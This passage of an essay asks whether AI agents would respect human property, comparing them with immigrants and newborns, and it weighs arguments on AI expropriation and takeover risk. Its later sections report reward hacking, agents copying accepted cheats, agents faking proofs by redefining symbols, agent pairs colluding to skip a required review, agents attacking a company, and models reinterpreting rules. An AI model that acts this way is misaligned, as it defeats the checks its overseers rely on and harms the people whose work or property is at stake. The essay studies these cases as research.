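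Assadi uses Russia as an example of what happens when a government seizes everything. Between 1918 and 1921, under War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and abolished private trade. In the AXRP interview he said industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. Lenin gave up the policy within a few years.

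Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so we can't attribute all of this to the seizures. A more serious problem for the comparison is that the Bolsheviks took grain from the people who grew it, and a farmer who expects to lose his crop will plant less. Retired humans who lost their shares would not produce less, because they were already producing nothing.

### Who would be next

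In the AXRP interview, Filan argued that property rights are useful because people who do valuable things need them to plan and invest. If humans do nothing valuable, AIs could draw an obvious line between owners who produce something and owners who don't, and take only from those who don't.

Assadi replied with a sketch of a future economy in which humans are the least capable group, below three kinds of working AIs called A, B and C, from weakest to strongest. If the Bs and Cs took human property on the grounds that humans were useless, the As would be alarmed, because AI progress will one day make them useless too, and they will still own what they saved. The Bs and then the Cs will eventually be in the same position, so a rule that lets the useful take property from the useless would be bad for them as well.

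Obsolescence plays the same role here as old age in Hammond's game. An AI will never be an old human, but like one, it may well become an owner with nothing to sell. On AXRP, Assadi also suggested, more speculatively, that AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, as some company founders do. He put no weight on the idea, and Filan pointed out that anyone building an AI to work would prefer one without that wish.

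How much protection this gives depends on numbers nobody knows, but an example with invented numbers shows which ones matter. Suppose a generation of AIs would gain 10 by seizing human wealth. It owns 50 and has a 0.5 chance of becoming obsolete while it still owns this wealth. If it seizes human wealth, later AIs will follow its example and, once it is obsolete, take 30 percent of the 50, which it would otherwise have kept. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.3 × 50, or 7.5. This is less than the gain of 10, so it seizes human wealth. The expected loss equals the gain if later AIs would take 40 percent, and rises to 12.5 if they would take 50 percent, in which case it refrains.

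| Situation | Chance of obsolescence | Share then lost because of the seizure | Expected loss | Decision (gain of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later AIs partly follow the example | 0.5 | 30% | 7.5 | Seize |
| Later AIs follow it more fully | 0.5 | 50% | 12.5 | Refrain |
| Upgrades usually prevent obsolescence | 0.1 | 50% | 2.5 | Seize |
| A rule exempts all AIs and will probably hold | 0.5 | 5% | 1.25 | Seize |

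The last row weakens Assadi's argument the most. If AIs agree that nobody may take property from an AI, useful or not, they can dispossess humans without endangering their own property. The table's expected loss of 5 percent assumes a one in ten chance that the agreement fails and an obsolete AI loses half its wealth. As AIs become surer that the agreement will hold, the expected loss approaches zero.

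The sums leave out Assadi's other cost, the work and investment that stop when owners become afraid. If that immediately cost the generation another 10 percent of its wealth, the loss in the first row would rise from 7.5 to 12.5, and the generation would leave the old their property. But owners stop investing only if they think their own property could be taken next, so a rule that reliably exempted AIs would remove most of this cost too.

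Timing matters just as much. The generation in the table owns five times what it could seize, but an early generation might own 5 in a world where humans own 50. Even if it were certain to become obsolete and then lose everything, it would risk 5 to gain 50. So the fear of being next can restrain AIs only if they become rich before they become strong enough to seize what people have. That is an argument for letting them own property early, as Assadi proposes, but it also means the protection is weakest at the start.

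Finally, the prospect of losing its own property later gives an AI a reason not to seize human property only if the seizure would cause that loss. If later AIs would rob obsolete owners regardless of what happened to humans, an AI would gain nothing by sparing humans.

### Do owners really reason like this?

Filan offered a present-day test. People increasingly expect AIs far more capable than they are. If they feared that those AIs would treat them as they treat weaker beings, they would have a reason to stop killing pigs, but hardly anyone has stopped for that reason. His impression was that people who work on AI risk, who have thought about such things more than most, are vegetarian more often than the general public, but that most of them still eat meat.

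Assadi made two replies in the AXRP interview. The first was that most people have never considered the idea, whereas AIs will know from the start that later AIs are coming. The second was that pigs do not keep the rule themselves, since they will attack people and other animals, so a person who kills one is not breaking an arrangement that both sides observe. The second reply is better. Humans and AIs who had traded under one law for decades would have such an arrangement, and other owners would learn more from a breach of it than from the slaughter of an animal. Filan weakens the first reply by pointing out that AI researchers have considered the idea and mostly carry on as before.

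Filan also worried about accidents. Even if no AI has good reason to seize human property, each might have a 0.5 percent chance of doing so anyway, and once one has, the others have less reason to hold back. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would start is about 63 percent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system. In the simulated lines of Offerman and colleagues, which had no such policing, a minority of selfish players was enough to ruin cooperation for almost everyone else.

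### AIs that never grow old

The third row of the table illustrates another of Filan's objections. Engineers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas human brains evolved and were not designed for improvement. Engineers can also record everything an AI learned from and inspect its workings more closely than neuroscientists can inspect a brain. An AI that expects upgrades to keep it useful has little to fear from a rule that useless owners lose their property. With a 0.1 chance of obsolescence, the AI in the table would seize human wealth even if becoming obsolete meant losing all its own, because its expected loss would be only 5.

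Assadi asked in return why people could not have upgrades too. They might become digital copies of human minds, which would be about as easy to alter as an AI. This could save people in another way, since those who stayed useful would not have to rely on anyone's restraint. But it would not restore the AIs' fear of obsolescence, so it would not reassure anyone who would rather stay as they are.

Progress might also end. If AIs one day become as good as physics allows, the best of them will never become obsolete, and they will be in the position of the last player in Hammond's game. If the As expect this final generation to take everything from the obsolete, however well the As have behaved, they gain nothing by sparing humans now.

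Assadi thinks such a limit is very far away. He also argued in the AXRP interview that an economy can keep changing after its technology stops improving, because fashions and ways of running companies change. The AIs that are best at making one year's popular products may be the wrong ones for the next year's. If so, even a perfect engineer could lose its job, and no generation of AIs would be known to be the last. An uncertain end is much less damaging than a certain one, so this reply is stronger than it first appears, although it relies heavily on changes in fashion.

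Assadi argued that AIs that really are safe from obsolescence might still leave humans their property for fear of a strike. Filan imagined a workforce of 60 percent such AIs and 40 percent lesser ones, with humans doing no work. If the top AIs dispossessed humans, the lesser ones might refuse to work on the old terms, and the top AIs could lose more in higher wages than they gained in property. Filan answered that the top AIs could destroy the lesser ones and run copies of themselves on the same machines, a temptation that human conquerors do not have. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the lesser AIs could threaten to destroy themselves and their machines. He added that an economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, so the top AIs would just have to build more of them after destroying the old ones.

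Both men agreed that it is an open question whether valuable computers would stay so easy to wreck. Either way, the strike protects humans only if the lesser AIs believe that the attack on humans threatens them too. If they have a reliable promise that it doesn't, they have no reason to strike.

### Three rules that would leave people out

Assadi accepts that his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they would gain by switching to another focal point. He considers three alternatives, each of which would give property rights to some AIs and none to people.

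Under one of them, a single superintelligence would own everything. An AI that could defeat everyone else and supply all its own needs would have nobody to coordinate with and no reason to respect property. Assadi's only defence is that this is unlikely, because it would require AI to improve itself extremely fast. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates when AIs do the research, and if it is below 1, progress peters out.

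Estimates of *r* are very rough. Assadi finds one from a chess program the most credible, and it is also the lowest. Research on crop yields has typically had an *r* below 1, while estimates for computer chips run from 2.5 to 5. He thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 for AI in recent years, but supplies of chips and data grew fast in those years, and a sudden explosion would have to happen while both stayed nearly fixed. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 percent.

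He expects AI to spread gradually instead, because its abilities are uneven. In January 2026 the best models could beat most professional programmers at competition problems but could not fully replace a junior developer. While such gaps last, AIs and people need each other, and AIs get used to owning things under human law. But the gaps are closing quickly. By the end of 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading labs. This progress makes 5 to 10 percent look low, though it doesn't prove that an explosion is coming. It also shortens the period in which AIs could build up property worth protecting.

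Another rule would reserve property for AIs that are far better than people at acting together. If such AIs could make perfectly reliable agreements, they would not need property to keep the peace, and could divide up human wealth by treaty. Assadi answers that intelligence does not remove the usual obstacles to a bargain. Each side still has secrets it cannot safely reveal, and neither can be sure the other will keep its word. AIs could show each other their inner workings, but neural networks are too opaque for this to give much assurance. They could jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one party might hide a back door in it.

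He also compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people by methods the ice cream seller may never understand, yet it does not take his cart. But Amazon would have to answer to courts and police stronger than it is, and the example does not show who would play their part for AIs. In the AXRP interview, Filan added that AIs might make a leap in coordination as large as the human leap to language, which would leave people as unable to take part as ants are in a market. Assadi granted that this was possible, but replied that some useful AIs would probably miss each such leap and would then have the same reason to worry as the As.

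The remaining rule, in the last row of the table, lets every AI own property and bars every human from owning it. Assadi doubts that AIs would unite around this rule, because most ways of dividing the world into two groups never lead to a war, and future coalitions might each contain both people and AIs. He thinks that denying AIs rights is the surest way to make them see themselves as one side, and he points to slave revolts such as Haiti's, after which the new ruler ordered the killing of the French who remained. He also recalls Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler but turned against the regime when its persecution went further than he expected and reached Christians of Jewish descent, some of them in his own congregation.

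Niemöller's experience shows that such limits can fail, but sometimes they hold. When the United States drove the Cherokees off their land, one of the conquests Assadi discusses, white Americans did not start to doubt their own title deeds. The line between AIs and humans is at least as easy to see as the one that protected white Americans. Digital copies of human minds might blur it, and so might families, firms and governments in which people and AIs had long owned property together. Assadi's argument is much stronger for a world like that than for one in which owners divide cleanly into machines and people.

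He does not claim that property rights would make people safe. In the AXRP interview, he put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that outgrows the rest of the economy so quickly that it doesn't depend on it.

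Filan also asked about smaller losses, such as a war in which people lost a tenth of their property. Assadi thought this much more likely if AIs have no rights, but he expects wars, revolutions and some expropriation either way. Smaller losses are a problem for his theory because they might not frighten anyone. Governments tax wealth and inheritances today without causing owners to abandon their businesses, and AIs could levy a special tax on owners who do no work. If each generation of AIs took a tenth of what people had left, people would have about 35 percent of their original property after ten generations. Ten human generations span about 250 years, but AI developers now replace their models within months.

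## Whether newcomers need shared values or only shared law

The owners in Assadi's argument leave each other's property alone because they fear for their own, so they don't need to share any values. Hanson similarly advised in 2009 that good law is preferable to shared values. If he is right, what AI agents want hardly matters as long as they keep the law. But an agent needs some motive to keep the law, and human newcomers bring motives they acquired growing up among other people.

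### Hanson's case for law

Hanson starts with a person who has to leave home and choose another country. She would hardly look for one where the people are short, stupid and sickly. Nor would she choose by the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about such things as religion, family and politics. She would go where she already knew and liked people, where her skills were in demand and goods were cheap, and where she need not fear for her life or livelihood. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

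1. People should judge whom to admit to their own country by similar standards, and so prefer capable newcomers who keep the law.
2. When two parties deal only by mutual agreement, both expect to gain, so neither has to care much what the other wants.
3. Robots that were capable and kept the law would be newcomers of this kind.
4. So people should worry less about giving robots the right values and more about having a law that both sides accept.

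People can trade without sharing values, as long as they have to keep their agreements. A landlord can collect rent from a tenant whose religion she thinks is absurd. But if he could keep the flat without paying, his aims would start to matter to her.

Hanson's two exceptions, for newcomers who could vote the law away or might revolt, both depend on what the newcomers want, since voters who value property will not vote to abolish it. He also expected newcomers who share the locals' tastes to have minor effects, such as crowding the hiking trails and bringing more of the food they like to local shops. These effects might be larger for AI agents, which would compete with people for electricity and land but would add nothing to the demand for food.

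A bigger difficulty is that the newcomers Hanson would admit are, by his description, already law-abiding. He shows that if newcomers keep the law, their other values matter little, but he does not explain why they would keep it. He observed that people coordinate to raise children to be law-abiding, and that wild animals make poor partners because they do not keep the peace. His argument therefore requires AI agents to share at least one value with people, respect for the law, or to have some other reason to obey it.

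### Carlsmith's reply

Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" AIs, or fearing them mainly because they are different. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, these people fear future AIs much more than future humans. They believe that AIs are more likely to murder, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have aims that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, so he concludes that the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

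Hanson gives two reasons for calling the beliefs false. He expects AIs to resemble people more than the worriers think, because companies will design them for jobs shaped around people, and law and social pressure will restrain them as they do humans. He also expects future humans to differ more from present ones than the worriers think, because human values keep changing.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs will have values like ours because companies will train them to fit into the human economy. He also thinks Hanson takes for granted that law would still restrain AIs if they held most of the hard power.

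An AI agent could fit in without having human values. A waiter who likes his customers and a waiter who only wants tips may give the same service for years, but their service may differ once the restaurant bans tipping. Training rewards a model's behaviour, which many different motives could produce. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, thinks present methods produce models that want high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

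Hanson replies that the organisations that make AIs and the customers who use them roughly choose the values that AIs act on. Those values show in everyday behaviour, and makers can test them by putting the AI in unusual situations. The disagreement is therefore partly about how good such tests are.

### What law takes for granted

Even if AI agents turned out to have strange values, Hanson could still say that law exists for dealings between people who disagree. The European survey of immigrants supports him, because closeness to natives' values only weakly predicted how well immigrants did. But the survey covered only humans, who already have a lot in common. Immigrants and natives may disagree about religion or the family, yet nearly all of them dread prison, want somebody's good opinion and know what a promise is. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who scores the most points among professional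 basketball players, because all of them are tall. The survey therefore doesn't show that AI agents would do well if they lacked what nearly all humans share.

Law relies on this common ground all the time. No statute lists every way of cheating a customer, so courts ask whether a trader acted in good faith, or what a reasonable person would have done, and expect everyone to know roughly what those standards mean. A shop can put its goods on open shelves because most customers would not steal them even if no one were watching. If every customer looked for a safe chance to steal, the shop would need a guard in each aisle, and it would have to supervise the guards as well, since they might also steal.

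AI agents have read far more law than any immigrant, so they will usually know what a court would call reasonable, but they won't necessarily care. Law can work without agreement about religion, politics or taste, but it works much less well without a general willingness to follow rules even when no one is enforcing them.

### How children acquire values

In 1951 the sociologist Talcott Parsons wrote of the "barbarian invasion" of newborn infants, a phrase he said others had used. Babies arrive knowing no law, language or manners, and they replace the whole population within about a century. Societies survive this because they socialise the young, teaching them local norms until the norms feel like their own.

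Around 2000 the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier turned this process into a model that many economists still use. Take distrust of strangers, one of the traits that Jones fears immigrants pass on. Let *q* be the share of people who have it, so that 1 − *q* is the share who trust strangers. Parents try to pass on their own attitude. Distrustful parents succeed with probability *d*, and trusting parents succeed with probability *t*. A child whose parents fail copies a random member of the population. From one generation to the next, the share of distrustful people then changes by:

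*q*(1 − *q*)(*d* − *t*)

Suppose 100 families have one child each, and 10 of the families are distrustful. Distrustful parents succeed 60 percent of the time and trusting parents 40 percent.

- Of the 10 children in distrustful families, 6 take after their parents. The other 4 copy somebody at random, and since a tenth of the population is distrustful, this adds 0.4 distrustful children on average.
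- Of the 90 children in trusting families, 36 take after their parents. The other 54 copy somebody at random, which adds 5.4 distrustful children.

The total is 11.8, so the share of distrustful people has risen from 10 to 11.8 percent. The formula gives the same increase, since 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 is 0.018. If the success rates never changed, distrustful people would become the majority in the twelfth generation, after about 300 years. If both kinds of parents were equally successful, the share would stay the same no matter how many children copied strangers.

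In the fuller version of the model, parents decide how hard to try to pass on their trait. Parents in a small minority try hardest, because their children would otherwise probably pick up the majority's trait from school or the street. Majority parents can try less, since their children will often pick up the trait from society anyway. As the minority grows, its parents try less and majority parents try more, until both groups succeed equally often and their shares stop changing. This helps explain why small religious groups can last for centuries without taking over. It also makes Jones's fear less alarming, since a norm can persist among immigrants' descendants without spreading to everyone else.

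### How an AI acquires values

Developers usually train a large AI model in two main stages. The model first learns to predict a vast amount of text, most of it written by people, and can then continue a sermon or a scam letter equally well. Developers then reward it for behaving like one particular character, such as a helpful and honest assistant.

In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents try to pass on their values first, and children whose parents fail pick up values from society. An AI learns from society first, through its writings, and the company that trains it has the final say. The early stage gives Hanson's position some support, because the AI learns human ideas of promises, fairness and ownership before anyone starts to shape its character.

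But the company's success or failure affects every copy of its model. If each of 100 families has a 40 percent chance of teaching its children to respect property, about 40 will succeed. If one company has a 40 percent chance of instilling that respect in a model that runs as a million agents, there is a 60 percent chance that none of them will have it. It is too simple to treat respect for property as something a model either has or lacks, because the same model can behave well in one setting and badly in another, but a human society never depends so much on how one household raises its children.

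Models from different companies may still make similar mistakes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that the preferences of different models became more alike as the models became more capable. They suspect that overlapping training text is the cause.

### The values models show

To measure these preferences, Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers presented each pair in both orders so that they would not mistake a habit of answering "A" for a preference. They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

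Models do not always give the same answer, so each outcome had an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ. The chance that a model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then:

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the average for *x* exceeds the average for *y* by exactly the denominator, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

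If models only repeated unconnected opinions, no such function would fit their choices well. The fit improved as models got larger. The largest models also had circular preferences in less than 1 percent of the triples that the researchers sampled, meaning that they preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

Hardly anybody would choose to teach a model some of these preferences. OpenAI's GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as worth one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It might have denied this if asked outright. Training can evidently leave a model with values that its maker did not intend and had not noticed.

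The findings about power are more encouraging. More capable models tended to be less in favour of outcomes that would give an AI coercive power (power through physical force), although there were a few exceptions. Models of all sizes moderately favoured power that did not involve force. This pattern seems to support Barnett's view, but it also seems to support Grace's list, on which newcomers sideline the locals without breaking any law.

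These findings concern what models said about imaginary choices, and the models are now old. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility only just over 60 percent of the time. Stated preferences are therefore an imperfect guide to action.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences by training it to match those of a citizens' assembly, which they simulated from American census data. The model's political bias fell, and the change carried over to situations outside the training. This is closer to a public school than to a private upbringing because something like the public decides what the model learns, though a company would still have to agree to the training.

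Newer models behave better in at least one respect. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test by the security startup Gray Swan of reward hacking, or getting a passing grade by exploiting flaws in the checking process. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Models from several other developers had rates of 10 percent or more. So developers can greatly reduce this habit through training. Gray Swan warns, however, that agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If each opportunity is independent, an agent with a 0.8 percent rate has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

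Low rates on tests also don't show what a model would do if it had more to gain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses this question for the company's own models. It argues that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be both widespread in a model and unknown to the company, based partly on experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

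METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

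The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or blacked out passages, but did neither. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, these models are safe at present because they lack the ability to do harm, so we can infer little about their values from their safety.

### Whom agents assimilate to

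Immigrants who adapt mostly adapt to natives, because natives are the people around them at work and at school. AI agents increasingly work among other agents. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied what agents pick up there (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026).

In each experiment the agents had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test rejected every correct solution. Their instructions forbade them to tamper with the tests or write code that merely produced the expected answer, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish properly. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted. When the record contained a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated. When the record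 contained only honest work, 4 percent did.

In one experiment, cheating spread among AI agents much more than it would have through the random copying in Bisin and Verdier's model. The 80 agents each saw unlabeled work from six teammates, one of whom had cheated. If each agent had copied a random teammate, about 13 would have cheated, but 61 did.

Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, and they copied it far more often when the record called it accepted. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

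Agents may be following the norms of their group, as people tend to do, or they may simply have learned from the cheat how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. Vaid allows for both explanations, but the copying of rejected cheats fits the second better. The difference matters less for the immigrant comparison than it might seem, because an agent that breaks a rule as soon as it learns how was not much attached to the rule.

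Several results are more hopeful. Early warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. With one cheater among six teammates, a single warning cut the number of cheats from 61 to 12 out of 80, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the record contained an accepted cheat, 82 percent still cheated after a warning. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. The habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, with the figure falling to 39 percent.

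Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the accepted cheats it was shown, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So agents don't necessarily copy what they find around them, and their maker's training can affect whether they do. Vaid notes, however, that other researchers found the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. His experiments all used one kind of problem, most used one OpenAI model, and in most he planted the first cheat himself.

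*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked together on 71 mathematical problems under instructions not to cheat. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make the theorem trivially true. Nobody had planted this exploit. The system automatically put every accepted proof in a shared library. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, agents looking there for good technique found fraudulent proofs instead.

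The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that other agents in the same group resisted by auditing suspicious proofs, warning their peers, organising boycotts and lodging complaints. All 100 agents ran on the same model and had the same training, so what each one encountered during the work apparently determined whether it cheated or resisted. The agents reproduced both fraud and whistleblowing, which are both common in human writing.

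Two agents can also settle into a norm that neither started with. *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech. Pairs of agents checked each other's work over ten tasks and earned points for correct verdicts. The rules let an agent approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the logs averaged 5,289 characters and an agent could send at most 1,000 per round. Agents that obeyed had to keep rejecting good work and earned nothing. In 94 percent of the runs, the agents at some point colluded to approve work without the complete log, and in 79 percent this became their normal practice.

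Some pairs openly agreed to ignore the rule. In others, one agent broke it first and its partner followed once the reward arrived, or both ignored it without discussion. Human colleagues often do the same when a form is unworkable, so this is hardly evidence of alien values. But it does mean the agents gave more weight to each other and to the points than to the people who wrote the rule.

Developers now raise AI agents partly among their peers. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach goals together. When OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, one of them wrote "We should obey collective", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Immigrants who live and work only among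 themselves also adapt more slowly to the country around them, but their children, unlike these agents, usually go to school with the natives' children.

### Values that change during the work

An agent that runs for months may change without any retraining, simply because it remembers things. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for behaviour that moves away from an agent's original instructions because of biases that build up in its memory. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents.)

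Tests of this are recent and mostly indirect. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as thrift or impatience in agents' memories, then gave the agents tasks to which those preferences did not apply. The preferences made tool use worse in all eight models tested, at rates of 38 to 83 percent, compared with 5 to 12 percent when the memories were neutral.

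Deeper values seem steadier. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), researchers assigned values to simulated people and had models play them through many conversations. By the stricter of two measures, only 1.9 percent of the characters played by GPT-4o changed their values, and 6.4 percent of those played by Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model. Yet the simulated society's overall mix of values ended up different from the one the researchers had assigned, which a check of individual agents' stability alone would have missed.

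Correcting an agent may also be harder than changing it. *Layered Mutability* (2026) tested agents by making a two-sentence edit to their descriptions of themselves, letting them collect 50 new memories, and then restoring the original descriptions. The agents' answers still differed from their original ones almost as much as they had before the restoration. The new memories may have preserved the change, but the test compared the wording of answers, so it could have detected a change in style without a change in values.

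### Would reflection preserve respect for property?

Hanson responds to people who fear AI by pointing out that human values also drift. He argues that they have changed dramatically over the centuries, mostly because of competition, chance and economic change, and only a little because of reasoned argument. Even without AI, he expects people ten generations from now to have values very different from ours. He asks, in effect, why anyone who accepts that prospect should be frightened by strange AI values.

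Carlsmith replies that if future humans would fill the world with things that are worthless to us, even on reflection, we should try harder to influence their values too. He finds this uncomfortable because it suggests controlling our descendants. He also rejects the argument that we should be glad the ancient Greeks did not impose their values on us. Almost anyone is glad that earlier people did not give them different values, including a society that loved suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve of us if they understood everything we do.

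One traditional view is that a change in values is harmless if it follows reasons the earlier generation would have accepted, and that the rejection of slavery was such a change. Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature, but on this view we could persuade him that he was wrong. Hanson denies that most changes in values have been like that.

Slavery weakens the hope that reflection will protect property, because slaves were property. Britain compensated their owners when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies, while the United States paid most owners nothing. Hardly anyone now thinks the owners had a claim worth respecting. An AI agent that thought hard about ownership might use this human argument to reach the same conclusion about people who own AIs. Assadi's proposal would remove this particular dispute, because people could no longer own AIs with lasting goals of their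 own.

How reflection would change an agent's respect for other property depends on why the agent had that respect. If it cares about people's ownership for its own sake, it will probably want to go on caring. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their preferences had reversed, especially their strongest preferences. Those models did not actually resist retraining, and a preference for keeping one's values protects bad values as much as good ones. But the finding is some reason to expect a firm respect for property to last.

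If the agent respects property only as a means to something else, it will reconsider from time to time whether doing so still serves that end. Its answer will depend on the calculations in Assadi's argument and on how powerful people still are, and it may eventually stop respecting property.

The agent might also keep the rule but reinterpret it. It could decide that consent given under a misunderstanding does not count, or that land nobody uses is nobody's property. The recent experiments suggest that this is the most likely way for agents to stop respecting a rule, since those that cheated seldom seem to have rejected the rule openly. Some of Vaid's agents reasoned that past records showed the cheat to be acceptable. Rzeczpospolita reports that an agent in the collusion experiment noted that its instructions required it to reject the work, decided that they were only a guideline, and approved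 the work to earn more. A model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its behavior, so these explanations may be excuses, like those people make when they bend rules.

Carlsmith has since suggested that safe AIs could treat certain rules as a filter on their actions. An honest person of this kind refrains from lying herself, rather than trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. A rule against taking property could work in the same way and survive many changes in the agent's other goals. He recognises, however, that an agent with a strong long-term aim may search for an action that the filter fails to catch, and a clever agent will be good at this.

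An owner and a trespasser may each be sure that their own self-serving reading of the law is right, but a judge decides the case. This is the best support for Hanson's preference for law, since a shared court can settle what a rule means between parties who would never agree on it. It works as long as the losing party, human or AI, accepts the verdict or cannot avoid it.

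## Legal standing, identity and punishment

A court can settle a dispute only if it knows who the parties are and can make the loser comply. Governments arrange this for human newcomers long before anyone sues. An immigrant typically gets identity papers, then permission to work, then several years of conditional residence, and may then become a citizen. Until then, the government can deport her for a serious crime. A child gets a birth certificate and guardians who act on its behalf, and gains full legal capacity at a set age. AI agents have not gone through most of these steps.

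| Step | For a person | For an AI agent today | Proposed for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity papers | One name for one body, for life | Accounts and passwords, but no common register | A public register |
| Permission to work | The state decides | The owner decides | Licences for fields such as law and finance |
| Probation | Years of residence on conditions | Tests before release, mostly by the maker | Limits that loosen as an agent builds a good record |
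| Citizenship | A secure right to stay, and a vote | Nothing | Property and contract rights, without a vote |
| Deportation | Removal to another country | Shutdown by the owner or maker | Loss of money, computing and legal recognition |
| Guardianship | An adult acts for the child | The owner or user answers for the agent | A registered human who answers for everything it does |
| Majority | Full capacity at a set age | Nothing | No counterpart |

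Agents today are most like children under guardianship, but a guardian has to act in the child's interest, whereas an agent works in its owner's interest. Guardianship also ends at a set age. Legislators can set that age because children mature at roughly similar rates, but a model's age is no guide to its judgment.

Without a register, AI agents may be hard to trace. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that even a company must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there. The police can look for an immigrant without papers because she has a face and has to sleep somewhere, but an agent may run on several computers at once and be gone an hour later.

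### Who answers for an agent today

An agent's principal, the person or company it works for, is normally legally responsible for what it does. This rule is adequate for small errands but harder to apply as instructions get broader. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. A principal is also normally responsible only for what an agent had, or appeared to have, authority to do. If somebody tells an agent to make a million dollars, a judge could read the instruction as authorising almost anything or almost nothing.

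Four American states have ruled out treating AI agents as legal persons. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) reported. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

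More states may pass such laws. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022, many with nearly identical wording, and finds almost no organised opposition. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it had not become law by 21 April, the date of the latest action listed in LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026).

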